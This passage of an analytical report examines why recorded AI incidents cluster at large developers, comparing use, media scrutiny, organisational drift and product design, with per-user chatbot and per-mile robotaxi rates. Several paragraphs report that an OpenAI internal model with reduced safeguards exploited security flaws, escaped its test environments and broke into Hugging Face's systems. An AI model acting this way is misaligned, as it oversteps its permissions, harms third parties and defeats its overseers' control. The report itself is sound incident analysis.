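The results fit the attractive-target explanation much better. Besides being larger, the companies that suffered attacks had higher market valuations and more intangible assets. Companies were financially constrained, meaning that they had trouble raising money, in only 5% of the company-years with an attack, against 32% of those without. If hackers mostly looked for weak defences, the companies least able to afford security should have suffered more attacks.

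But the data include only successful attacks, so we can't tell from them whether a large company may suffer more because more hackers try or because each attempt is more likely to work. Only the first explanation would mean that it is a more attractive target.

The same paper contains a simple economic model that helps here, although its authors used it to study what companies do after an attack. A company loses C if hackers succeed, and it pays A/p for enough security to keep the probability of a successful attack at p. Its expected total cost is pC + A/p, which is lowest when

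p = √(A/C)

Large companies suffer more successful attacks than small ones, even though they presumably have more to lose. In the model, a company with four times as much to lose (C) and the same A buys enough extra security to halve its risk. For the model to fit, A must therefore rise faster with size than C does. This means large companies must be harder to defend, whether because more hackers try or because they have more systems to protect.

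Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility, the complex-systems explanation. *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk*, which analysed breaches from 2013 to 2021, found that firms that adopt more new technology have a higher risk of a breach. It argues that new systems give attackers more entry points and leave employees less sure of what to do. If large firms run more new systems, this could explain part of the effect of size, but a study would have to measure both firm size and the use of new systems to find out.

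UCCS explains the repeat breaches that Peng and colleagues found by saying that large firms are more visible and have more complex financial and technical systems. It adds that firms with high R&D spending have trade secrets worth stealing, and that firms with high spending are often better known. These are interpretations of the associations and were not tested separately.

Kamiya and colleagues' results don't support the point about trade secrets. They found no clear association between R&D spending and attacks after controlling for other company characteristics, and the attacked companies spent less on R&D as a share of assets (1.9%, against 4.2% for the rest). However, their sample covers only thefts of personal information, so it excludes attacks that took only designs or formulas.

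Management may matter as well. Among otherwise similar companies, those whose board had a risk committee were less likely to suffer an attack. For a company with the average chance of attack, 0.47% a year, the coefficient implies a fall to about 0.13%. The committees may not be the cause, since a board that sets one up may also spend more on security. Nwankpa and Schooley (2025), in *Understanding the antecedents of repeat data breach incidents for firms*, propose that reliance on outside suppliers and frequent changes of executives contribute to repeat breaches. They point out that researchers have done little work on what makes a second breach more likely.

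Hackers' choice of targets can't explain breaches that involve no hacker, such as a mislaid laptop. Hacks made up only 37% of the breaches in the hazard study, while accidental disclosures made up 18%, lost or stolen portable devices 14% and paper records 11%. If large organisations have more breaches of these kinds too, the likelier reason is that they have more employees, devices and files. Estimating the effect of size separately for hacks and for accidents would test this, but none of these studies reports doing so. The result for accidents would also be the closer comparison for AI behaviour failures, which happen without an attacker.

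## Four explanations for the concentration

Hackers' preference for large targets may explain part of the link between company size and data breaches, but behaviour failures involve no attacker, so the concentration of AI incidents among a few large developers needs other explanations. These developers may have more users, face closer scrutiny from reporters and regulators, have staff who learn to ignore warning signs, or make riskier products.

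A simple equation shows where each explanation fits:

recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents recorded

Wider use raises exposure, and closer scrutiny raises the share of incidents recorded. An organisation's habits and the design of its products both affect the incident rate. Exposure, incident rate and the share recorded multiply together, so fairly ordinary differences can produce a huge gap. If incident rates were the same everywhere, fifty times the exposure and three times the chance of being recorded would still produce 150 times as many recorded incidents, which is about the gap between the five leading listed companies and the rest.

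### Use

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this explanation in January 2026 after Elon Musk shared a post blaming ChatGPT for nine deaths. Altman replied that "almost a billion people use it" and that some of them may be mentally very fragile, according to NDTV's *Don't Let Your Loved Ones Use It* (2026).

OpenAI's own figures strengthen the argument. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 850 million weekly users reported for December 2025, those rates would mean about 1.3 million and 600,000 people a week. A chatbot with 5 million weekly users and the same rates would have about 7,500 and 3,500. If both chatbots handled these conversations equally well, ChatGPT would still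 give 170 times as many harmful replies.

The conditions of use matter as well as the amount. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a self-driving car in a more complex environment has more chances to fail. Altman's remark about fragile users makes a similar point. A chatbot open to the general public has more dangerous conversations per user than one that only helps accountants with spreadsheets.

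ChatGPT receives about 71% of all web traffic to generative AI, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. If use alone explained the concentration of incidents, and web traffic measured use well, ChatGPT should also have about 71% of the incidents involving generative AI products.

### Scrutiny

Companies rarely disclose their own failures publicly. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' securities filings reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. The databases therefore depend mostly on other people noticing a failure and thinking it worth writing about. A dangerous answer from ChatGPT is more likely to make the news than the same answer from an obscure app, which journalists may never hear about. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research that relies on these databases.

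Use and scrutiny are hard to separate because the most popular products are also the most closely watched. The technology news site CIOL combined the two explanations when it wrote "Where usage concentrates, scrutiny follows" about ChatGPT, the tool named most often in the records of the 346 AI incidents counted for 2025.

Large developers can also monitor their own products more closely. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its 2025 update and estimated how often ChatGPT fell short in real conversations. It warns that the relevant conversations are so rare that small changes in method can greatly change the estimates. A start-up without such monitoring might have the same failures and not know.

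Good monitoring raises a company's count in a public incident database only if the company or someone else publishes the failures it finds. It could also lower the count, because a company that spots a fault early may fix it before anyone outside hears of it.

Publicity about one company's incident can also lead others to disclose theirs. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta said their AI systems had also gone rogue. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes these admissions as a response to the OpenAI case. If so, some of the recorded increase came from companies' willingness to disclose failures, and the timing of the reports doesn't reliably show when the failures began.

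### Organisation

A company can also have repeated failures because its staff get used to warning signs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions people regard the departure as normal. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen; the people who approved Challenger's last launch believed it was safe.

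Barkett and colleagues describe four causes of this drift: pressure to deliver, false confidence from past success, "structural secrecy", and the loss of independent oversight. Structural secrecy means that the division of labour and layers of management keep safety information from the people who need it, even if nobody is hiding anything.

Challenger is their example of pressure and false confidence. For years, engineers had recorded erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The launch schedule kept slipping, and eventually anyone who wanted a delay had to prove that launching was unsafe. In January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the next morning's cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

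Barkett and colleagues think AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat one model's uneventful release as evidence that a more capable model will be safe. Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Willison (2025) discussed Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused serious economic harm.

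The accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, illustrates structural secrecy. Operators had been handling small faults informally and did not report them systematically. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. The reactor partly melted down. Barkett and colleagues compare this to an AI company whose safety team works apart from the product team and can't stop a release. They cite safety researchers who left several AI companies and complained publicly that products came before safety.

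The Boeing 737 MAX is their main example of failed oversight. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing modified an existing aircraft, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' concerns. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Similarly, AI developers mostly write and enforce their own safety policies.

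Some evidence from OpenAI partly fits this account. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI has since admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signs. However, Barkett and colleagues describe noticing a signal and deciding that it is normal, which is different from missing it.

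The argument is mainly about pressure, and a small company can also be under a lot of it. Barkett and colleagues call the leading AI laboratories "adolescent institutions", none much more than a decade old, and partly blame their immaturity. But the five listed companies with the most AI incidents are all more than twenty years old. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

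Size could still make some of the causes worse. A large company has more departments and layers of management that a warning must pass through, and it may have more influence over its regulators and a longer run of successful releases to feel confident about. But a start-up that needs to impress investors with its only product may be under more pressure to release it than Alphabet is. Barkett and colleagues don't compare large organisations with small ones, so we can't tell from their paper which effect is stronger.

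The case studies also can't show how often this drift leads to an incident. The three disasters were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and the studies include no organisations that had the same habits but avoided disaster. Only the 737 MAX had a second disaster from the same fault, the pattern most relevant to recurring failures.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on AI companies, such as researchers' departures and repeated changes to safety policies, would also fit a company that was learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking what prompts the policy changes. If companies change their policies after new safety findings, they are probably learning, whereas changes that follow competitors' moves would point to drift. To find out whether size matters, a researcher would have to make the same check for small developers.

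### Product and model

Altman defended ChatGPT by pointing to its number of users, but he criticised Musk's companies for what they had built. NDTV reports that he blamed Tesla's Autopilot for more than 50 deaths and complained about unspecified "Grok decisions", referring to the chatbot from Musk's company xAI. Musk also criticised design when he said that AI should not "pander to delusions". Neither man was a neutral judge, but both relied on the explanation that some products cause more harm because of what they do.

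The most obvious factor is what a developer allows its system to do. Grok users generated images of real people, including minors, in bikinis, and X later said it would limit the image features. A chatbot that can't make images can't fail in this way, however many people use it. Tesla's Autopilot controls a car, so its mistakes can kill people who have never used it. This may be why Tesla has more recorded incidents than Apple, a much larger company.

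The capability of a developer's models matters too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July incident mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and says the models involved were running under reduced safeguards. Because this model had no public users, the size of ChatGPT's audience can't explain the incident. The number of tests OpenAI ran might help explain it, but so would the model's ability to find security flaws and the company's decision to reduce safeguards. The missed warnings also make it an organisational failure, so the incident can support both the capability and organisational explanations.

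Developers also differ in how much they spend on safety, and OpenAI's 2025 update suggests that safety work can change a product quickly. The October version of GPT-5 gave an estimated 65% fewer undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations than the August version. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's size can't have changed nearly as much in two months. But OpenAI made these measurements itself, and the test cases were deliberately hard. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which responses were desirable.

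On this view, size matters only because other things that affect incidents tend to come with it. A large developer can afford to train more capable models and put them into more products, which may raise its incident rate, but it can also afford more safety work, which should lower the rate. The product explanation therefore doesn't imply that large developers are more dangerous per use.

### What each explanation predicts

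The four explanations would lead to different results if a researcher could measure how much people use each developer's systems, run the same safety tests on all of them, and date every incident.

| Explanation | Recorded counts | Recorded rates | Equal inspection | Time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Rise in proportion to use | Same for large and small developers | Same failure rate for similar tasks | Shorter at large developers, but unaffected by earlier incidents |
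| Scrutiny | Rise faster than use | Higher at famous developers | Difference between famous and obscure developers disappears | Reports bunch together after publicity |
| Organisation | Higher where pressure is strong and warnings go unheeded | Higher at the same developers, whatever their size | More known faults still unfixed | The same failure returns after a warning |
| Product and model | Higher for riskier products | Differ between one developer's products | Differ with permissions, capability and safeguards | Change after a new model or feature |

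Counts are the weakest test, because all four explanations can produce high counts at large developers. Incident rates can distinguish the effect of use from that of scrutiny. If scrutiny is the cause, the gap in rates between large and smaller developers should be wider for minor incidents than for deaths, because a death is likely to be reported whoever made the system, while an embarrassing chatbot answer may become news only if the chatbot is famous.

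Equal inspection would not show whether use or scrutiny explains the concentration, since neither implies that large developers' systems are worse. Separating organisation from product also takes care, and a researcher could do it by comparing several products from one company. If all of them have old faults that the company knew about, its way of working is a likely cause. If only one product fails often, the cause is more likely to be the product itself.

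The Poisson model predicts an average time between incidents of 1/(rE), where r is the incident rate and E is exposure. At an invented rate of 0.02 incidents per million users a year, a developer with 100 million users would have one every six months on average, and a developer with 5 million would have one every ten years. If use is the only cause, an incident last week does not change the chance of another this week.

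Normalisation of deviance suggests that a harmless failure may make people more confident and lead to the next failure sooner, whereas a disaster may frighten the company into changing. A study that combined minor and serious incidents could miss both effects because they would partly cancel out.

Evidence on rates is in "Does the concentration remain after counts are divided by use?", evidence on inspection is in "Are large developers' failures more often found and reported?", and evidence on timing is in "Does one incident make another more likely at the same developer?".

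### How a simulation combines the explanations

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built several of these ideas into a simulated market. Six fictional AI companies compete for users over 40 monthly rounds. The researchers wanted to study how keeping benchmark questions secret affects the companies, but they also needed a rule for how often incidents happen. Each company starts with a 20% chance of an incident in a month, and the rule then adjusts it:

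chance = 0.20 × (1 − 1.5s) × (0.3 + 1.5m) × √M + 0.02k

Here s is the share of the company's budget that goes to safety, m is its market share, and M is the size of the market relative to its starting size. k is the number of major or critical incidents the company has had in the past 15 months, capped at five. The result can't fall below 2% or rise above 50%, and a regulator's sanction cuts the chance by a quarter. The paper doesn't state the order of the steps, so adding the term for past incidents last is an assumption.

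At the start of the simulation, when M is 1, the rule gives these monthly chances:

| | 5% market share | 40% market share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of budget on safety, no serious past incidents | 5.8% | 14.0% | 2.4 |
| 30% of budget on safety, no serious past incidents | 4.1% | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| 15% of budget on safety, five serious past incidents | 15.8% | 24.0% | 1.5 |

The larger company has eight times as many users but only 2.4 times the chance of an incident, because the 0.3 in the formula gives even a company with no users some risk. If both companies were equally safe per user and the smaller one had a 5.8% chance, the Poisson formula would give the larger one about 38%. The simulation therefore makes large companies much safer per user, which is quite different from the use explanation.

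Past incidents can both raise and lower the chance of another. A serious incident adds two percentage points to the chance for 15 months, which Dave and colleagues justify by saying that past harm raises future risk. But in the version where companies follow fixed rules, a major incident also leads the company to move 8% of its budget from research to safety. If that shift took full effect at once, the larger company's chance would barely change, from 14.0% to 13.8%, while the smaller company's would rise from 5.8% to 6.9%. The spending shift then fades faster than the two-point increase.

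The rule does not account for differences in scrutiny. Customers, regulators and investors learn of incidents whichever company has them, so a small company can't have a failure that nobody notices. The simulation also leaves out mental health effects and overreliance on chatbots, and a quarter of its incidents are security breaches. It is therefore a poor match for the ChatGPT cases that Altman and Musk argued about.

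All the numbers in the rule are modelling choices. Dave and colleagues took the AI Incident Database into account when they chose the 20% starting chance, but they did not estimate the effects of market share or past incidents from data. They call the simulation a "hypothesis generator". If larger companies in the simulation have more incidents, or companies with past incidents have more later, that is partly because the researchers wrote those effects into the formula.

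## Does the concentration remain after counts are divided by use?

In automated driving, the company with the most recorded crashes has a low crash rate per mile, so its high count comes from the large number of miles it drives. For chatbots, whether the concentration remains depends on how use is estimated. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of incident rates across AI developers of different sizes, so most of the comparisons below are rough calculations from partial data.

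### The slope test

A researcher with incident counts and exposure figures for many developers could fit a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log(expected incidents) = a + b × log(exposure)

The slope, b, measures how steeply incidents rise with use. If b is 1, a developer with ten times the use has ten times the incidents, so large and small developers have the same rate of incidents per unit of use. If b is 1.2, the larger developer has about 16 times the incidents, which is a higher rate. If b is 0.8, it has only about six times the incidents, which is a lower rate.

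The formula uses the expected number of incidents because many small developers have had none, and zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression models this expected number, so developers without incidents can stay in the sample. Leaving them out would overstate the incident rate among small developers.

The slope can't separate safety from scrutiny. If the incident rate grows in proportion to exposure^β and the share of incidents recorded in proportion to exposure^γ, the earlier equation for recorded incidents gives

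b = 1 + β + γ

A slope of 1.2 could therefore mean that large developers' products are more dangerous per use, or that people report more of their failures. A slope of 1 could result if their products are safer per use but people report more of their failures, because the two effects could cancel out.

Errors in exposure data also pull the slope towards zero. Overestimating a developer's users makes it look larger than it is, with few incidents for its apparent size, and underestimating them does the opposite. Enough of these errors can produce a slope below 1 even when every developer has the same number of incidents per user.

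### Crashes per mile

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. It doesn't require them to report how far the vehicles drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage anyway, which makes it the only large operator with a usable crash rate.

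*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, examined the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because companies sent updates and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. For instance, General Motors and Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned, both reported Cruise's crashes. Teoh and colleagues then removed incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't crashes. That left 736, of which Waymo had 488, Cruise 141 and Zoox, a smaller operator, 53.

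Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in late June 2025. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), citing a Bloomberg analysis. An earlier count by Electrek found a similar rate of nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, but it took the mileage from a chart in Tesla's earnings report.

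| Operator | Period | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless only | July 2021–December 2024 | 372 | about 50 million | 7.4 |
| Cruise, driverless only | July 2021–December 2024 | 112 | no usable figure | unknown |
| Zoox | July 2021–December 2024 | 53 | no usable figure | unknown |
| Tesla robotaxis, Austin | June 2025–January 2026 | 14 | about 0.8 million | 17.5 |

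Waymo has far more crashes than Tesla but less than half the rate. Allowing for chance, Tesla's 14 crashes over that distance are consistent with an underlying rate of about 10 to 29 per million miles, and even the bottom of that range is above Waymo's rate. For the two rates to match, Tesla's cars would have had to drive about 1.9 million miles, more than twice the estimate. A line through the two companies has a slope of about 0.79, but any two points fit a line perfectly, and these two come from different years.

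Cruise's mileage is missing, but its crash count allows a rough comparison with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. In 2023, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes that met or might have met this test, and Waymo had 16 in about 9 million miles. To match Waymo's rate, Cruise would have needed to drive about 22 million driverless miles that year before it stopped driverless operations in October. Most of Cruise's crashes were in San Francisco, where Waymo's own rate was higher that year, but matching even that rate would have required about 16 million miles. Cruise therefore had the higher crash rate unless it drove much further than Waymo.

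There is no similar check for Zoox. The data list none of its 53 crashes as driverless, so even if its mileage were known, a comparison with Waymo's driverless cars would mix two kinds of operation.

Waymo's growth provides another rough estimate of the slope. Between 2023 and 2024, its driverless miles rose from about 9 million to 40 million, while its possibly police-reportable crashes rose from 16 to 47. The slope is about 0.73, but with so few crashes the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.1. Waymo may have become safer as it grew, or its crash rate per mile may have stayed the same.

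Waymo's reported total had grown to 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is about 182 injury crashes, a large number of repeat incidents for one operator. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same cities.

This is the company's own analysis, but IIHS researchers reached a similar result for the earlier period. They found 1.28 possibly police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

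### Why the driving rates are only roughly comparable

Crash rates depend partly on the city. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An operator that works only in San Francisco could therefore have three times the crash rate of an equally careful one in Phoenix. Tesla's early robotaxi figures all come from Austin, while most of Waymo's miles come from other cities.

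The human figures are uncertain too. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Waymo included crashes not reported to the police and gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues counted only police-reported crashes across the whole urban area. The choice of adjustments could change a comparison between two operators just as much.

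The reporting rules have also changed. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. A new version of the order, in force since 16 June 2025, raised the threshold for property damage. All of Tesla's robotaxi crashes fall under this narrower rule, so a wider duty to report can't explain its higher rate. But nobody has screened Tesla's 14 crashes as Teoh and colleagues screened Waymo's, which would probably have removed at least one, a collision with a fixed object in a parking lot.

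Waymo had about three and a half times as many crashes as Cruise, but fewer than twice as many that were possibly police-reportable. These made up 18% of Waymo's crashes and 35% of Cruise's. Counting all crashes, however minor, therefore exaggerates Waymo's share of the harm.

The level of automation matters most for Tesla, because many of its AIID entries involve "Level 2" driver-assistance features, which require a human to supervise the car. Waymo's robotaxis are "Level 4" and need no human driver within set conditions. Under the federal order, companies must report serious crashes for both kinds of system, but less serious ones only for fully automated driving, according to NHTSA. For example, a tow-away alone makes a crash reportable under NHTSA's 2025 order only if the vehicle has an automated driving system. Tesla's driver-assistance features would therefore look safer per mile than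 a robotaxi with the same crashes. Companies have also confused the two categories in past reports, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the data.

Many of these crashes aren't behaviour failures. Teoh and colleagues thought the automated vehicle was probably the main contributor in only 23 of the 159 crashes that were possibly police-reportable. In 13 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Tesla's more recent reports have the same problem. In *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, Alvarez (2026) describes two robotaxi incidents from mid-June to mid-July 2026, both involving a human driver who hit a stopped or parked Tesla. Two a month is close to the pace of late 2025, but we would need the mileage to tell whether the rate per mile has fallen.

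California has published both mileage and "disengagements", the occasions when a test car's automation hands over control or a human takes over. Lin and colleagues warn against using these reports to rank companies. Each company chooses its own routes and testing strategy, and the reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation. A company that sends its cars to the hardest junctions to find faults would have more disengagements per mile than one that tests in an empty business park.

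### Whether AIID tracks real incidents

Chatbot makers do not have to report incidents the way self-driving car companies have to report crashes, so any incident rate for chatbots depends on counts from AIID. California also requires companies to report collisions during self-driving tests, so AIID's driving counts can be compared with those reports to check how closely the counts track actual incidents.

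*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID had zero to four incidents a month, and the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20.

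Researchers tried to sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", the way health agencies describe an epidemic. When they applied the same rules to both sources, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

AIID's monthly incident count was almost flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles driven fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that more driving, not worse safety, accounts for the incidents. However, their test gave a p-value of 0.27, so random variation could easily produce a decline of that size.

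Because the statistics alone did so poorly, they recommend that experts combine incident data with what they know about a technology. In their example, the expert assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so total mileage determines the number of incidents. This is close to assuming a slope of 1, so the example isn't evidence for that slope.

AIID's coverage of chatbot failures may be better or worse than its coverage of crashes. Many of California's collisions were too minor for journalists to cover, while a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is likely to make the news. Still, the weak correlation is a good reason to distrust small differences between chatbots' rates.

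### Incidents per chatbot user

Cybernews, a technology news site, counted the 2025 AIID entries that involved the main chatbots. ChatGPT had 35, while Grok, Claude and Gemini had 11 each. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it had about 4.4 incidents per 100 million weekly users.

Each of the others would have needed about 250 million weekly users to match that rate. Comparable weekly figures for them are hard to find, but two indirect measures help, the first of which is web traffic. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main generative AI sites at around 60% by late 2025, and PolitiFact's figure is 71%. If users are split among the sites in the same proportions as traffic, ChatGPT's rivals together had between about 330 and 530 million weekly users.

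A December 2025 survey, which Mengesha and colleagues also cite, gives a different result. About 72% of US adults who had used chatbots for health information had used ChatGPT, and 47% had used Gemini. Applying that ratio to ChatGPT's 800 million users gives about 520 million for Gemini.

| Chatbot | Incidents, 2025 | Estimated users | Incidents per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35 | 800 million | 4.4 |
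| Gemini, from the survey | 11 | 520 million | 2.1 |
| Gemini, Grok and Claude, if ChatGPT has 60% of traffic | 33 | at most 530 million | at least 6.2 |
| Gemini, Grok and Claude, if ChatGPT has 71% of traffic | 33 | at most 330 million | at least 10 |

When use is measured by web traffic, ChatGPT's three rivals have a higher combined incident rate than ChatGPT, so the largest developer has fewer incidents per user. When use is measured by the survey, Gemini has about half ChatGPT's rate. Both results could be true if Claude and Grok have much higher rates than Gemini, but the two estimates of use are hard to reconcile. If Gemini had 520 million users, it would account for nearly all the use that web traffic attributes to ChatGPT's rivals. Web traffic misses people who use Gemini inside Google search, and the survey counts anyone who has ever asked a chatbot about their health.

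The rivals' counts are also small. A rival with 11 incidents in a year could have an underlying yearly average of about 5 to 20. One misclassified case changes that rival's rate by 9% and ChatGPT's by 3%.

Cybernews's counts mix behaviour failures with misuse and copyright disputes. Allmendinger and colleagues found that misuse made up 8% of matched incidents and 43% of all incidents. If ChatGPT's share is within that range, removing misuse would lower its rate from 4.4 to between 2.5 and 4.0. The rivals' rates would fall too, but not necessarily by the same proportion, because a chatbot popular with programmers may attract more hackers, and one that makes images may attract more people who want to create fake nudes.

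Copyright cases distort the rates in another way, because a lawsuit over training data has little to do with how many people use the product. For illustration, suppose every developer has three such cases, plus four other incidents per 100 million users. A chatbot with 800 million users would have 35 incidents, or 4.4 per 100 million. One with 50 million users would have five, or 10 per 100 million. The smaller developer would look more than twice as dangerous, and the slope would be about 0.7, even though both products were equally safe to use. Any kind of incident whose number doesn't grow with use would distort the rates in the same way.

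### Small developers with high rates

If Character.AI, with 45 million monthly users, had the same rate of incidents per user as ChatGPT, it would be expected to have about two AIID incidents in 2025. Five or more would suggest a higher rate, since a developer with ChatGPT's rate and that many users would reach five in only about one year in twenty.

Lawsuits over deaths allow a rough per-user comparison of OpenAI and Character.AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a law firm's post saying that OpenAI was facing its eighth wrongful-death lawsuit by May 2026. At the same rate per user, Character.AI would have faced about 0.45 such lawsuits. In January 2026, CNN reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers' mental health and suicides, which implies at least two deaths. That is more than four times the expected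 number, though if the two companies' rates were equal, chance would still produce two or more about 8% of the time.

The comparison has other weaknesses. ChatGPT's user figure is weekly and Character.AI's is monthly, so the real gap may be wider. The lawsuits also cover different periods, and a grieving family is more likely to sue once another has.

If Character.AI's rate is higher, its size is probably not the reason. Mengesha and colleagues note that character platforms are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users. A large company that offered the same product to the same teenagers might do no better. Still, the case shows that a developer with a small market share can have a serious problem.

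The Character.AI case isn't enough to show that small developers are generally worse. It stands out because of the deaths, and nobody writes about companion apps that have had no incidents. If 100 apps with a million users each all had ChatGPT's rate, about four of them would have an incident in a given year. Each of those four would appear to have a rate of 100 incidents per 100 million users, about 23 times ChatGPT's, while the other 96 would show none. Looking only at the apps with incidents would therefore make small developers seem much worse than they are.

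### Incidents and use over time

Two papers from 2026 compare growth in incidents with growth in use. Both suggest that AI is causing fewer incidents per use, but neither compares one developer with another.

Trout and colleagues wanted an equivalent of deaths per mile driven for the most advanced AI, to help insurers price the risk. They averaged four measures into an incident index: AIID entries, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. They built a usage index from ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and businesses' spending on access to models, which was given double weight. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

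The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 recalculations that left out one or two of the measures. In the exception, the only incident data left were the two companies' own figures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

The same bias could affect most of the 44 versions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Trout and colleagues suspect that AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the rate appear to fall even if nothing had improved. They also call the incident index a very noisy signal because it combines real harm, prevented harm and unproven legal claims. They have only three yearly data points and warn that businesses have reasons not to disclose failures.

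In the analysis of OpenAI alone, moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8. On logarithmic scales, that is a slope of about 0.93, compared with 0.45 for the two indices. OpenAI's figures show little sign that the rate per message fell. The growth in actions and reports may also reflect better detection, because a company that spends more on finding harmful content will find more of it.

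Mengesha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the estimates described earlier, which cover chatbots' responses to people who talk about suicide or self-harm. Allowing for uncertainty in these estimates, they gave a 59% chance that use rose while the rate fell, and a 10% chance that the rate rose. The remaining 32% covered cases too close to call.

Their estimate can't be used for the slope test because it applies OpenAI's data to every chatbot, which assumes that Character.AI is as safe per conversation as ChatGPT.

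If the overall rate is falling, though, comparisons between developers need to use figures from the same year. Otherwise, a developer whose products were used most in 2023 would look worse than one that became popular in 2025, when everyone's products were safer.

### Users, hours, tasks and permissions

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a general chatbot has 800 million weekly users who each spend an hour a week on it, and a companion app has 40 million who each spend ten hours. In a year, the chatbot has 32 incidents and the companion app has eight.

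| | General chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100 million users | 4 | 20 |
| Incidents per billion hours of weekly use | 40 | 20 |

The companion app is five times as dangerous per user but half as dangerous per hour. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the app would care about the risk per user, while someone comparing how well two models handle a conversation would want something closer to the risk per hour. Hours matter in the suicide cases because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

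Incidents could also be divided by the amount of text that models process, but this would favour the developers of the most advanced models. Trout and colleagues point out that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, can use many times more text for slightly better results. A developer could halve its incident rate on this measure by making its model process twice as much text per answer, even if just as many answers did harm. Google's total amount of text is especially high because it runs AI on every search.

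Nobody measures the use of some tools, such as free deepfake software. Abraham and colleagues instead counted the "stars" that eight deepfake projects had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They halved the weight of each star every two years to allow for people losing interest. A star is a bookmark, so someone can star a project without ever running it, or make thousands of fraudulent videos with it without starring it. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

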